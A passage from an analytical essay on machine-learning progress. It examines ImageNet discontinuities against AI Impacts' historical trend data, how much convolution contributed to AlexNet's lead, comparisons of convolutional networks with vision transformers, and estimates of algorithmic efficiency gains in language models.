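The ImageNet organisers also ran a localisation task, in which a system had to name an object and draw a box around it. The winning error fell from 42.5% in 2011 to 34.2% in 2012, 29.9% in 2013 and 25.3% in 2014. It dropped to 9.0% in 2015, when a Microsoft team won with much deeper convolutional networks. AI Impacts' method doesn't work for the 2012 result because there was only one earlier result. Applied to 2015, it gives a discontinuity of about 2 years on the raw error, 5 on the logarithm and 12 on the reciprocal. On the two scales AI Impacts prefers, this was a bigger break than AlexNet, and on one of them it was substantial.

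In object detection, where a system must find every object from 200 categories, the large improvement came in yet another year, 2014. Systems are scored by mean average precision, which rises when they find more objects and raise fewer false alarms. The best score rose from 23% in 2013, the task's first year, to 44% in 2014. Russakovsky and colleagues found that larger training sets explained little of this, since each addition of data raised the score by only about one to four points. Most of the improvement came from better methods, but one earlier result is not enough to calculate how many years of progress at the usual rate it equaled.

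Older benchmarks have different problems. The traffic-sign contest that Cireșan's network won in 2011 has no series of earlier scores to compare the result with. On the MNIST digits, the best error fell from 0.7% in 1998 to under 0.3% about 14 years later, a relative drop of roughly 6% a year. Even if the whole drop had come on the last day, it wouldn't be much of a discontinuity, because AI Impacts subtracts the years that passed.

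PASCAL VOC would be the best second check, since it began in 2005 and had a much longer record than the ImageNet contest when AlexNet appeared. But its roughly 20,000 images were too few to train a network of AlexNet's size from scratch, so convolutional networks probably had to be trained on ImageNet before they could do well on PASCAL. In that case, a break in the PASCAL scores would have come after 2012 and would partly reflect the arrival of ImageNet's data. If earlier progress on PASCAL was slow, the break could also equal more years of prior progress than the break in the ImageNet contest did.

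Another yardstick is human performance. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (AI Impacts, 2020) tested five people without special training on the top-5 task and found error rates from 11% to 26%, with a median of 19%. The 2011 winner was about level with the worst of them, AlexNet beat the median, and the 2014 winner beat them all. One of Russakovsky's colleagues, who had practised on hundreds of images, achieved 5.1%, which the winning network beat in 2015. AI Impacts counts at least 14 years from LeNet-5 to the untrained level and only three more to the trained one. Five volunteers are a very small sample, but their results show why 2012 seemed so important, because AlexNet's jump was modest in years of progress but fell within the range of human performance.

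### The wider record

A four-year discontinuity would be unremarkable in most of the trends AI Impacts studied. Across 38 trends, it counted 88 discontinuities of at least ten years, including 39 of at least a century. Most of these came from sparse or erratic data, in which a new point can easily miss the trend line by a decade or more. The group therefore calls a discontinuity robust only if a researcher judges that it clearly departs from an established trend. Only ten events produced discontinuities that were both robust and larger than a century.

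The ten include the Pyramid of Djoser, the George Washington Bridge, the *Great Eastern* and the first two transatlantic telegraph cables. They also include the German gun that shelled Paris in 1918, the non-stop Atlantic crossing of 1919, the first intercontinental missile, a superconductor and nuclear weapons, the most extreme case. Explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half to twice the power of TNT by weight. The first nuclear weapons were around 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump equal to some 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Grace lists AlexNet among the cases without a robust discontinuity, as "only a few years ahead" of a very short trend.

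Chess programs are a better comparison for AlexNet than bombs are. Their ratings rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a 2008 result four years ahead of the trend stood out to Grace. AlexNet was also four years ahead on the logarithmic scale, but with only two years of earlier data, no one could tell whether that was a lot.

The kind of measure also matters. AI Impacts found 73 of its 88 discontinuities in 16 trends for features that are desirable but aren't a product's main purpose, such as the height of a building. In six trends that measured how well a product does its job, it found only two, neither large. An error rate in naming pictures is closer to the second group. People can build a very large ship by spending enough money on size alone, but they can't lower an error rate as directly by spending money.

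The Atlantic flight suggests how AlexNet's jump may have happened. Aircraft could not affect the speed record until they had the range to cross the ocean, and by then they were far faster than ships. If a new method competes from the start, the record starts improving faster once it overtakes the old one. The record jumps only if something keeps the new method out until it is well ahead. Cireșan's group had fast convolutional networks in 2011 but was using them to win handwriting and traffic sign contests, not ImageNet. If someone had entered a weaker version of AlexNet in the ImageNet contest that year, the same progress might have come in two smaller steps.

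### How often to expect a break

Of the 38 trends, 12 (32%) had at least one large and robust discontinuity, but the sample leans towards abrupt changes. AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of abrupt progress by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching for images of graphs with sudden jumps. It then favoured cases that looked discontinuous and had easily found data, and left around fifty suggestions unfinished. It therefore treats its figures as an upper bound on how common discontinuities are in similar trends, though a loose one, because it studied some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps. Grace came to think that large discontinuities were more common than she had believed, partly because the group found several where it wasn't looking for them.

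Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors presumably weren't thinking about discontinuities. After reading briefly about each, he judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably hadn't. He considered 12 of the discontinuities big. Assuming that closer study would confirm about a third of these as large and robust, he estimated that 4 in 50 technologies, or roughly 10%, had one. The big discontinuities took 88 years to appear on average, counting from 1750 or from the technology's beginnings, so he estimated a chance of about 1% a year for a technology that has one at all.

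These figures imply a chance of about 1% for an arbitrary technology over an arbitrary decade. AI Impacts' average of 0.001 large robust discontinuities per trend per year gives the same result. The agreement is reassuring but partly a coincidence, because the group's trends include thousands of years in which almost nothing happened. For AI, Sempere raised his estimates to 30% and 2% a year, partly because he thought the language model GPT-3 might have been a discontinuity. Those estimates imply a chance of about 5% over a decade, though he admitted that he had no principled way of making the adjustment.

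Someone who had worked on the AI Impacts investigation replied that Sempere's 10% was reasonable but might be too high. Of the eight technologies on both lists, AI Impacts had found discontinuities in three, all of them large and robust. Excluding one technology that Sempere had marked as doubtful, the confirmation rate was three out of seven, higher than the one-third he had assumed. But some of his entries were broad fields such as robotics, which count if any one of their many technologies jumps, so the rate for a single technology should be lower. Sempere then compared his broad and narrow entries and found big discontinuities in 24% of each, though medium-sized ones were more common in the broad fields.

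His yearly rate has another weakness. The 88-year average covers only technologies that have already had a big discontinuity. Including those that have not had one yet would lengthen the average and lower the yearly chance.

More importantly for the next decade of machine learning, both estimates concern jumps of roughly a century of progress. AlexNet was a much smaller jump, so even a perfectly reliable prior of 1% or 5% wouldn't tell us how likely another AlexNet is. Sempere's looser category of big discontinuities may be more relevant. It doesn't require a single leap; he includes radar because its several versions during the Second World War came so quickly. By that standard, the 86% fall in ImageNet errors between 2011 and 2015 arguably counts as a discontinuity.

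### Is progress in AI unusually lumpy?

The economist Robin Hanson looks at the size of individual advances rather than the shape of a trend. He calls progress lumpy if a large share of it comes from a few big advances. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, he argues that progress usually isn't lumpy, and that AI is no exception.

Part of Hanson's evidence comes from citations. Most papers receive few, and the most cited papers account for only a modest share of the total. The distribution looks much the same in every field once adjusted for the field's average number of citations. If machine learning advanced in unusually large jumps, Hanson would expect its citations to be unusually concentrated. He also draws on studies of innovation, which find that most gains come from many small improvements. The speed and efficiency of the best locomotives, for example,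 rose fairly smoothly from about 1800. Big ideas tend to need many small ones before they work, which spreads out their effect. AlexNet fits this description well, since it combined an old architecture with faster chips, a large dataset and assorted tricks.

Hanson accepts that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, was a lump, meaning a single large gain. But he thinks it was in line with the lumps of the previous 70 years of computing. He also thinks one large gain should hardly change estimates of how gains are distributed, just as one large earthquake hardly changes what seismologists expect of earthquakes. Two big lumps in a row would be stronger evidence.

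Suppose, for illustration, that a gain as big as AlexNet comes on average once every ten years in a lumpy field and once every twenty in a smooth one. Someone who starts with even odds between the two and sees at least one such gain in a decade should raise the probability that the field is lumpy to about 62%. Seeing at least two should raise it to about 75%. If people pay attention to a field because it has just had a big success, even 62% is too high after one gain.

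Citations are an imperfect guide to the size of an advance. Hanson recognises that they might depend on how a paper ranks within its field, in which case every field would show the same distribution however lumpy its progress was, but he thinks this is unlikely. In the same conversation, he forecast that human-level AI was at least a century away. That looks far too long in late 2026, but it is a mistake about the speed of progress, and very fast progress can still be smooth.

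As a counterexample, a reader of the interview told Hanson that image recognition and machine translation had both improved abruptly, and that the ImageNet error had fallen by more than ten percentage points in four years, mostly because researchers had scaled up one type of neural network. By Hanson's standard, two lumps should count for more than one. But these weren't independent, because both fields adopted large neural networks trained on fast chips, so they may be a single lump. That would still matter, because an advance that spreads across several fields is bigger than one confined to a contest.

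Hanson answered that some part of any large area is always progressing faster than the rest, so the question is whether the fast part was unusually big. He also thought the improvement would look much less like a break if measured against the hardware and other resources that went into it. This second argument isn't convincing for AlexNet if resources are measured in money, since the network trained in less than a week on two gaming GPUs. It is stronger if they are measured in arithmetic operations. The GPUs gave Krizhevsky's team far more computation than earlier researchers had, and the graph of winning errors doesn't show how well another kind of network would have done with the same amount.

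## How much of the gain came from convolution itself?

The answer depends on what replaces convolution. When trained on the ImageNet contest's 1.2 million images, a multilayer perceptron using 2023 training methods classifies about half as many images correctly as AlexNet did. With billions of images and similar compute, convolutional networks and vision transformers perform about equally well. Convolution also can't explain why error rates kept falling after 2012, because AlexNet already used it.

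Krizhevsky's team never trained AlexNet without convolution, so we have to estimate convolution's contribution to the 2012 result from other experiments. Most of these were done much later, and they change one ingredient while keeping the rest the same as far as possible.

### Rebuilding the 1989 network

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the Bell Laboratories zip-code network and then tried to improve it with 33 years of hindsight. The original digits seem to be lost, so he shrank MNIST digits to 16×16 pixels and used as many as in 1989. On his laptop, training was about 3,000 times as fast as on the original workstation. His copy misread 82 test digits, compared with 102 for the original. He then made the following changes, keeping each one as he went on:

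| Change | Test errors |
|---|---|
| Copy of the 1989 network | 82 |
| Outputs as probabilities, with an error measure to match | 87 |
| A newer rule for adjusting the weights (AdamW) | 72 |
| Random shifts of the training images by up to one pixel | 43 |
| Dropout, and ReLUs instead of S-shaped curves | 32 |
| About seven times as many training images | 24 |

The new error measure let the network fit every training digit perfectly but did not improve its performance on new ones. The shifts produced the largest gain, 29 fewer errors, which points to a limit of convolution. A convolutional layer can detect a stroke wherever it appears, but this network's last layers are fully connected and have to learn from examples that a digit one pixel further left is the same digit.

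The convolutional layers kept the same layout throughout. Modern training techniques cut the errors by 61%, and the extra data brought the total reduction to 71%.

Both gains required more computation. Modern training needed 80 passes through the data instead of 23, which would have extended the three-day training run of 1989 to more than ten days. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, cite the experiment as halving the error without additional compute, which overlooks the extra passes. With 50,000 digits and the 1989 training method, the network made 54 errors but needed 100 passes. That meant showing it a digit 5 million times instead of 168,000, which would have taken about three months on the old workstation.

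After that, Karpathy ran out of easy improvements. Many later inventions, such as residual connections (shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output), mostly help much larger networks. He concluded that further large gains would have required a larger network, which in 1989 would have required a bigger computer.

He replaced convolution in only one of his trials, using a miniature vision transformer with about as many weights and as much arithmetic as the 1989 network. The transformer did worse. For a tiny network trained on a few thousand digits, convolution was the better choice even in hindsight.

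### Doing without convolution

With enough computation, networks without convolution could recognize handwritten digits as well as convolutional networks did. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) trained multilayer perceptrons on MNIST and reduced the error to 0.35%, or 35 of the 10,000 test digits. The best convolutional networks until then had made 39 or 40 errors. Luck could account for a difference that small, but most researchers had given up on multilayer perceptrons, so even a tie was remarkable.

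Their best network had 12 million weights, about 200 times as many as LeNet-5. Before every pass, a program rotated, stretched and bent all the training digits, so the network almost never received the same image twice. Training took nearly five days on a graphics card and would have taken about 40 times as long, or about half a year, on an ordinary processor. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011), the same group lowered the error to 0.31% by combining several such networks.

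Cireşan's group soon got even better results with convolutional networks, and photographs proved much harder for plain networks. At the time, though, a reader of these papers could reasonably have concluded that convolution was a workaround for slow computers. The group itself suggested that progress in hardware might matter more than progress in algorithms.

Bachmann and colleagues could find no published result for a multilayer perceptron on the ImageNet contest's images, so in 2023 they produced one. They compared it with ResNet-18, a small convolutional network with 18 layers. The table gives the percentage of test images for which the first guess was right:

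| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, unaltered images | 58.1 | 30.5 | 8.9 | 8.7 |
| Plain network, randomly altered images | 75.4 | 50.4 | 31.2 | 31.7 |
| Larger plain network, first trained on 12 million other images | 95.5 | 82.6 | 73.1 | 51.5 |
| ResNet-18, altered images | 93.2 | 75.6 | 68.9 | 69.7 |

The plain network's 31.7% on ImageNet is the nearest thing to the experiment that Krizhevsky's team didn't run. AlexNet got about 63%, according to Erdil and Besiroglu. The plain network had roughly 70 million weights, not many more than AlexNet's 60 million, and it learned from the same 1.2 million images. It got only half as many pictures right despite two advantages. It benefited from eleven more years of research on training, and it went through the images 5,000 times instead of 90, which by a rough count took six times as much arithmetic.

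The comparison is imperfect because Bachmann and colleagues shrank the images to 64×64 pixels. Their network received about a twelfth as many pixels as AlexNet, and ResNet-18 also had the full-sized images, so some of the gap must come from lost detail. But the effect of resolution would have to be very large to overturn the result. With the images available in 2012, a network without convolution would almost certainly not have won the contest.

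### Scarce and plentiful data

A multilayer perceptron has to learn to detect an edge separately in each part of the picture, from training images that happen to have an edge there. A convolutional network learns to do this once for the whole picture, which helps most when there are few training images.

Altered images can also supply the missing knowledge, because a network can learn from them that shifts and mirroring don't affect the answer. In Bachmann and colleagues' experiments, a plain network that trained first on 12 million unaltered images and then on CIFAR-10 scored 69.9% on the CIFAR-10 test. A network of the same design scored 75.4% after training only on altered versions of CIFAR-10's own 50,000 images. Altered images also led the network to learn more localised patterns, which a convolutional network has from the start. So a plain network that succeeds, like Cireşan's, may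 have learned convolution's assumptions from its data.

With 12 million altered images, the plain network overtook ResNet-18 on three of the four tests. This shows that data can make up for missing assumptions, but ResNet-18 had no extra images, so we can't conclude that plain networks catch up with convolutional ones on the same data. The larger plain network also averaged its answers over 100 pieces of each test image, which raised its ImageNet score by about eight points, probably because objects in ImageNet photographs are often off centre and plain networks have trouble finding them.

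The need for more examples also affects how best to use extra compute. Bachmann and colleagues found that the best number of weights for a plain network grows as compute to the power 0.35, and the best number of training images as compute to the power 0.65. With 100 times the compute, the network should have about 5 times as many weights and learn from 20 times as many images. Earlier work on transformers had found that both should grow about tenfold. A method with weaker assumptions therefore needs mostly more data to make good use of extra compute, and labelled photographs were scarce in 2012.

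The measured gap between plain and convolutional networks depends on what the experimenter keeps equal. *Interpolated-MLPs* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2024) compared a plain and a convolutional network, each with six layers of 1,024 units. On CIFAR-10, the plain network got 58.4% and the convolutional one 62.6%, a difference of only about four points. But equal width severely handicaps a convolutional network. A layer of 1,024 units has room for only four 16×16 maps, while AlexNet's first layer had 96 maps.

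Wu and colleagues also tried intermediate amounts of convolution. After each pass through the data, they replaced the plain network's weights with a weighted average of those weights and the convolutional network's. Giving the convolutional network a 1% share at each pass reduced accuracy to 51.5%, lower than that of either network alone. They suspect that the two networks reach different solutions and that averaging their weights spoils both.

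Convolutional networks still usually beat plain ones when training data are limited, and *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset* (2026) attributes this to convolution's built-in assumptions.

### What AlexNet shared with its hand-designed rivals

In 2012 AlexNet competed against hand-designed methods, not plain neural networks, and those methods shared some of convolution's assumptions. *Return of the Devil in the Details* (Chatfield, Simonyan and colleagues, 2014) describes one of the best, the improved Fisher vector. It applies the same formula to small patches of several sizes from all over the picture, mainly to record the directions of their edges. It then pools the results into a list of 327,680 numbers, which goes to a simple classifier.

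This method also works on small patches and treats every part of the image alike, so those two assumptions can't explain AlexNet's lead over such systems. AlexNet added several layers of filters learned from the labelled images. Convolution helped mainly by cutting the number of weights enough to make that learning possible with the data and chips of 2012.

Some of AlexNet's lead may have come from training technique rather than the network. Chatfield and colleagues noticed that researchers routinely trained convolutional networks on cropped and mirrored copies of the images, but hardly anyone did this for hand-designed features. When they gave both methods the same treatment, the older one improved in much the same way. However, their main tests were on the smaller PASCAL VOC collection, and the convolutional networks had already been trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million images. The experiment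 therefore shows that some of the gap came from training technique, but it doesn't separate the effect of the network from that of the additional data in the rest.

### Convolution against attention

Vision transformers are a better test of how much convolution matters when data are plentiful, because they are a serious alternative to it. In *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) adapted a design from language processing with as few changes as they could. Their network cuts a 224×224-pixel image into 196 patches of 16×16 pixels, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and adds a code for the patch's position. An attention layer then calculates how well each patch matches every other patch and updates it with an average of all the patches, weighted towards the better matches. Finally, a small multilayer perceptron processes each patch separately.

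The design keeps part of convolution. The same weights process every patch, and the step that turns patches into numbers is itself a convolution, with a 16×16 filter that moves 16 pixels at a time. The design leaves out the assumption, built into convolutional networks, that a patch's neighbours matter more than distant patches. Before training, the position codes contain no information about which patches are adjacent, but the network learned part of this structure from data. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that, after training, neighbouring patches had similar codes and some of the attention in the early layers covered only short distances.

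That takes a lot of data. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained on the contest's 1.2 million images alone, their transformers were a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. The researchers then trained on parts of a private Google collection of 303 million labelled images. A small transformer did much worse than a comparable convolutional network with 9 million images, but better with 90 million or more. On the full collection, transformers needed between a quarter and a half of the compute to reach the same accuracy, averaged over five tests. The researchers concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias".

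A weakness of the comparison was that its convolutional networks were lightly modified versions of a 2015 design. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) asked how much of the transformers' advantage came from attention and how much from the other changes since then. They started with ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network whose top prediction was correct for 76.1% of ImageNet images. Their target was Swin-T, a transformer that used about the same amount of computation and reached 81.3%.

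Training ResNet-50 in the way people trained transformers raised it to 78.8%, which closed half the gap before anyone had touched the network. The new recipe included 300 passes through the images instead of 90, and stronger alterations to the images. Liu and colleagues then copied design features from transformers one at a time, but never attention itself:

| Change to the network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
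| New training recipe only | 78.8% |
| Different number of blocks at each stage | 79.4% |
| Input cut into 4×4 patches | 79.5% |
| Separate filter for each feature map, and more maps | 80.5% |
| Blocks rearranged, and filters of 7×7 instead of 3×3 | 80.6% |
| Fewer ReLU-like steps | 81.3% |
| Fewer and simpler steps that rescale the units' values | 81.5% |
| Separate layers for shrinking the maps | 82.0% |

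No single change accounts for the result, and every change had appeared in earlier work on convolutional networks. The finished design, ConvNeXt, was slightly more accurate than Swin-T. Its largest version reached 87.8% accuracy after training on about 14 million images, compared with 87.3% for the largest Swin. But Swin transformers restrict attention to small windows, which reintroduces some of convolution's assumptions. In a separate test at three sizes, ConvNeXt and the original kind of vision transformer differed in accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, with similar numbers of weights and similar amounts of arithmetic.

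That left the possibility that transformers would pull ahead at larger scales. At Google DeepMind, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, trained convolutional networks called NFNets on about 4 billion labelled images. They compared the best one with three large vision transformers, which had trained on about 3 billion images. Two of the transformers had needed slightly more compute, and the third more than twice as much. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet after a final round of training on its own images, and compute in hours on one core of Google's TPU-v4 chip:

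| Network | Kind | Accuracy | Core hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 90.3% | 110,000 |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 90.2% | 120,000 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 90.3% | 130,000 |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 90.45% | 280,000 |

With one more training technique, the convolutional network reached 90.4%. The hours for the transformers are estimates because their developers used an older chip, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that NFNets suit the TPU-v4 better than other hardware. A small difference would therefore mean little, but a transformer advantage of two to four times should have been visible, and it wasn't. The 2020 figure was probably due more to the age of the convolutional design than to any general superiority of attention.

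Convolutional networks also benefited from billions of extra images, despite their built-in assumptions. The best NFNet trained without the extra data had reached 86.8%. Smith and colleagues concluded that compute and data matter most for any sensibly designed model, but they allowed that transformers may be more practical in some settings, such as when one system has to handle both text and images.

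More recent work supports this on a smaller scale. *Evaluation and Analysis of Deep Neural Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) compares the two kinds of network, with 95 and 97 million weights, in the same system for finding objects in satellite and aerial images. The convolutional version led by 11 percentage points on a common measure of detection on one dataset, and it also led on a smaller one. The gap narrowed on a larger dataset, as one would expect if transformers need more examples.

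Two other comparisons concern how closely networks resemble human vision. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) tested whether networks could recognise objects from broken outlines. Among networks trained only on the contest's images, convolutional networks got 32.5% right and transformers 31.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (2026) cites a controlled study from 2024 in which the two kinds predicted activity in the human visual system about equally well, and the training goal and choice of images mattered more than the design. These tests used quite different tasks from the ImageNet contest, so their agreement carries some weight, but none repeats Smith and colleagues' comparison with billions of images.

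### Progress after 2012, measured in compute

Researchers often compare improvements by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) retrained well-known networks on ImageNet and recorded how much compute each needed to match AlexNet. By 2019, the most efficient network needed 44 times less than AlexNet, a halving about every 16 months. At the original rate of Moore's law, chips would have become about 11 times more efficient over the same period.

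AlexNet and the networks that set these records were all convolutional, so the 44-fold gain came on top of convolution. The record holder, EfficientNet-b0, needed 22 times fewer passes through the images than AlexNet and half as much arithmetic per pass. Hernandez and Brown credit a factor of at least 4.3 to leaving out more of the connections between units, which extends an idea already in convolution. They credit another factor of 5.8 to residual connections and to rescaling the units' values during training, and 1.8 to letting a program search for the best layout. These factors multiply to about 45, but Hernandez and Brown based them partly on indirect evidence and warn that such gains may not combine this simply.

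The total gain is uncertain too. AlexNet reached almost its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold.

Erdil and Besiroglu instead fitted a statistical model to the published results of more than a hundred networks. They estimate that better algorithms halved the compute requirement every nine months, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 months. Over seven years, halving every nine months reduces the requirement by a factor of about 650. The ends of the interval give factors of about 10 and about 2 million, so Hernandez and Brown's 44 is well within the range.

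The choice of target accuracy adds to the uncertainty. In Erdil and Besiroglu's calculations, the time it takes for the required compute to halve falls from 7.7 months at 60% accuracy to 0.7 months at 88%, because an old method might need almost unlimited compute to reach an accuracy that only the newest ones achieve.

They also divided the credit between algorithms, compute and data, but the share of each depends on the order in which you add them, as Karpathy's digits show. If modern training comes first, it removes 50 errors and the extra data then remove 8. If the data come first, they remove 28 and modern training then removes 30. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore average over all possible orders, which in this example gives modern training 40 of the 58 errors, or 69%, and data the other 31%.

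Their method attributes 65% of the gain from AlexNet to ResNet-50, which used the same images, to algorithms and 35% to compute. It attributes 42% of the gain from AlexNet to a very large vision transformer to algorithms, 44% to compute and 15% to data. It attributes none of either gain to convolution, because AlexNet already used it.

The gains from convolution, training technique, data and chips roughly multiply, but they overlap. In Karpathy's experiment, data alone left 66% of the errors and modern training alone left 39%. If the two gains had multiplied exactly, 21 errors would have remained, but 24 did. The overlap can be much larger. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested improvements to language models separately and together. The individual gains multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but the combined gain was only 7.9. The paper attributes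 most of the progress in language models to changes whose value grows with compute, which would make any fixed factor misleading.

Hernandez and Brown's factor of 44 also leaves out whatever AlexNet gained over earlier systems. They suspect that the methods behind a new ability often bring a gain of 100 times or more, but they didn't try to measure this for AlexNet.

Bachmann and colleagues' results allow a crude estimate of convolution's share of the gain. Their plain network used about six times as much compute as AlexNet and was still far less accurate, so on the contest's images convolution was worth more than a sixfold increase in compute. How much more is hard to say. Going from 1,000 to 5,000 passes raised the plain network's accuracy by only three percentage points, to 31.7%. If every further fivefold increase added another three points, the network would need more than ten million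 times as much compute to match AlexNet, and with a fixed set of images it might never do so. But when both train on billions of images, a convolutional network needs about as much compute as a vision transformer to reach the same accuracy.

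## Can the value of a new method be seen while it is still small?

The value of a new method can sometimes be seen while it is still small, but a single small test may badly understate it. In 1998, LeNet-5 and the best support vector machine tied on handwritten digits, but that result didn't show how the two methods would compare on a million photographs. One method's advantage over another can grow with compute, so a forecaster needs to know how fast the advantage is growing as well as how large it is. The best measurements of this growth come from language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text.

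### Gains that grow with compute

A fixed factor such as Hernandez and Brown's 44 can't describe a gain that changes with scale, so Gundlach and colleagues treat the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute, f(C). The new method needs compute C/f(C) to match the performance that the old method reaches with compute C.

Suppose that both methods follow power laws. The old method's error is aC^(−α) and the new one's is bC^(−β), where a and b set the height of each curve and the exponents set its steepness. The new method matches the old one when

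a · C^(−α) = b · (C/f)^(−β)

Dividing by b and raising both sides to the power −1/β gives C/f = (b/a)^(1/β) · C^(α/β), and therefore

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β)

If the exponents α and β are equal, the gain does not depend on C. If β is larger, the gain grows without limit, however poor the new method looks at first. If β is smaller, any early advantage shrinks and eventually becomes a disadvantage.

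Gundlach and colleagues' own measurements supply an example. They compared a transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the standard design for language before 2017. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running memory of it, while a transformer uses attention to draw on all the earlier tokens at once. The measure of error is the loss, which is lower the more probability a model gives to the token that actually comes next. No model can bring it to zero, because text is partly unpredictable, so the researchers subtracted an estimated minimum of 1.9. The remaining loss was about 39.7 · C^(−0.067) for the LSTM and 86.2 · C^(−0.093) for the transformer, with C in arithmetic operations. The formula then gives f(C) ≈ 0.00024 · C^0.28:

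| Operations | LSTM's remaining loss | Transformer's remaining loss | Transformer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 6.2 | 6.6 | 0.5 |
| 10¹⁴ | 4.6 | 4.3 | 2 |
| 10¹⁶ | 3.4 | 2.8 | 7 |
| 10¹⁸ | 2.5 | 1.8 | 26 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.8 | 1.2 | 94 |

Each tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles the gain. In the top row, the transformer needs about twice as much compute as the LSTM, so someone who tested it only at that scale would reject it. The top two rows only illustrate the formula, because they fall below 10¹⁶ operations, where the fits start. Within the fitted range, the transformer was already well ahead.

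### Where the progress in language models came from

Gundlach and colleagues tested which inventions had made language models more efficient. In a small transformer with 3.6 million weights, they replaced one modern component at a time with an older one and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss. Rescaling the units' values after each layer instead of before it increased the compute most, by a factor of 1.87. The factor was 1.67 for an older rule for adjusting the weights, 1.44 for an older way of encoding each token's position, and 1.17 for an older activation function. Changing the schedule for the size of the training steps affected the compute by less than 5%.

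These gains overlap, so the modern transformer's total gain over the LSTM was 7.9, less than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the separate estimates. For four changes made to transformers after 2017, the predicted gain was 3.55 and the measured gain was 1.33. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine might run worse there than in a Model T, so the test would exaggerate how much better modern engines are.

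The next experiments varied network size from 1.6 million weights to 29 million for transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs. Undoing the four later changes barely altered the transformer's slope, but the LSTM's slope was clearly shallower. The transformer's gain was 7.9 at a remaining loss of 3.4, the same comparison as before, and 29 at a remaining loss of 2.5. Extrapolating the curves to the compute that developers used in 2017 gives a gain of about 77.

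The other change that mattered more at scale was a rule for dividing compute between model size and data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of it into size. By their rule, a developer with 100 times the compute should make the model about 29 times as large and use 3.5 times as much data. DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022 found that both should grow about tenfold. The two rules agree fairly well near the scale of Kaplan's experiments and diverge at larger scales.

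Gundlach and colleagues extended all of this to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a notable model of 2023. Because the gains multiply, their shares have to be calculated from logarithms:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | 12% |

The total gain is a factor of about 3,360, and the first two changes account for 88% of it. For someone with only 10¹⁶ operations, the same inventions might give a factor of 20, which is less than the factor of 32 that Moore's law alone would give over ten years.

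The changing slope is better supported than the total. An earlier study of speech models also found that transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs, though other studies of architectures and training rules found little difference in slopes. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) estimated the transformer's gain differently, using the compute figures in the 2017 paper that introduced it. Its estimate was 20 to 50 for models trained with roughly 10¹⁹ operations, and the fitted curves above give 49 at that point.

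The total of 3,360 depends on a much longer extrapolation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which discusses an earlier version of the study, describes it as "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". Small errors in slope produce very large errors over that distance. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% narrower or wider, with the result at 10¹⁶ operations unchanged, the total would be 485 or 35,860 respectively. The published curves also don't quite reproduce the published total. At 1.3 × 10²² operations they put the modern transformer about 360 times ahead of the LSTM, while the breakdown implies about 1,700, even excluding its factor of 2 for one later design. Rounding explains only part of the difference.

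The LSTM baseline is also questionable. It had a single layer. Two layers did worse in tests by Gundlach and colleagues, but far more people have worked on scaling transformers than LSTMs, and they accept that more thorough tuning might give the LSTM a better slope. They also trained on passages of only 128 tokens, which probably understates the value of attention in long texts.

### Many small steps or a few large ones

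In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) had described much smoother progress. From the published results of about 230 language models, they estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved roughly every eight months since 2012, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Between 2014 and 2023, that amounts to a reduction by a factor of about 22,000. They attributed a factor of 7.2 to the transformer, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

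Some of that smoothness comes from the statistical model, which assumes that algorithms improve by a constant percentage each year at every scale. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which the slopes changed over time. These fitted the data about as well, so the historical record alone wasn't enough to show whether progress had been steady. They warned that their data didn't directly show a 22,000-fold gain, and that some recent inventions might do little for small models.

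The same history can look smooth or abrupt depending on which method is the baseline. If developers switched from LSTMs to transformers and then invented nothing more, but used 4.1 times as much compute each year (roughly the historical rate for notable models), the formula above implies that their advantage over the LSTM would still grow by almost 50% a year, while their advantage over the first transformer would stay the same. Gundlach and colleagues make the same calculation for mixture-of-experts models, which are transformers that use only some of their parts for each token. They find progress of 63% a year relative to LSTMs and none relative to ordinary transformers.

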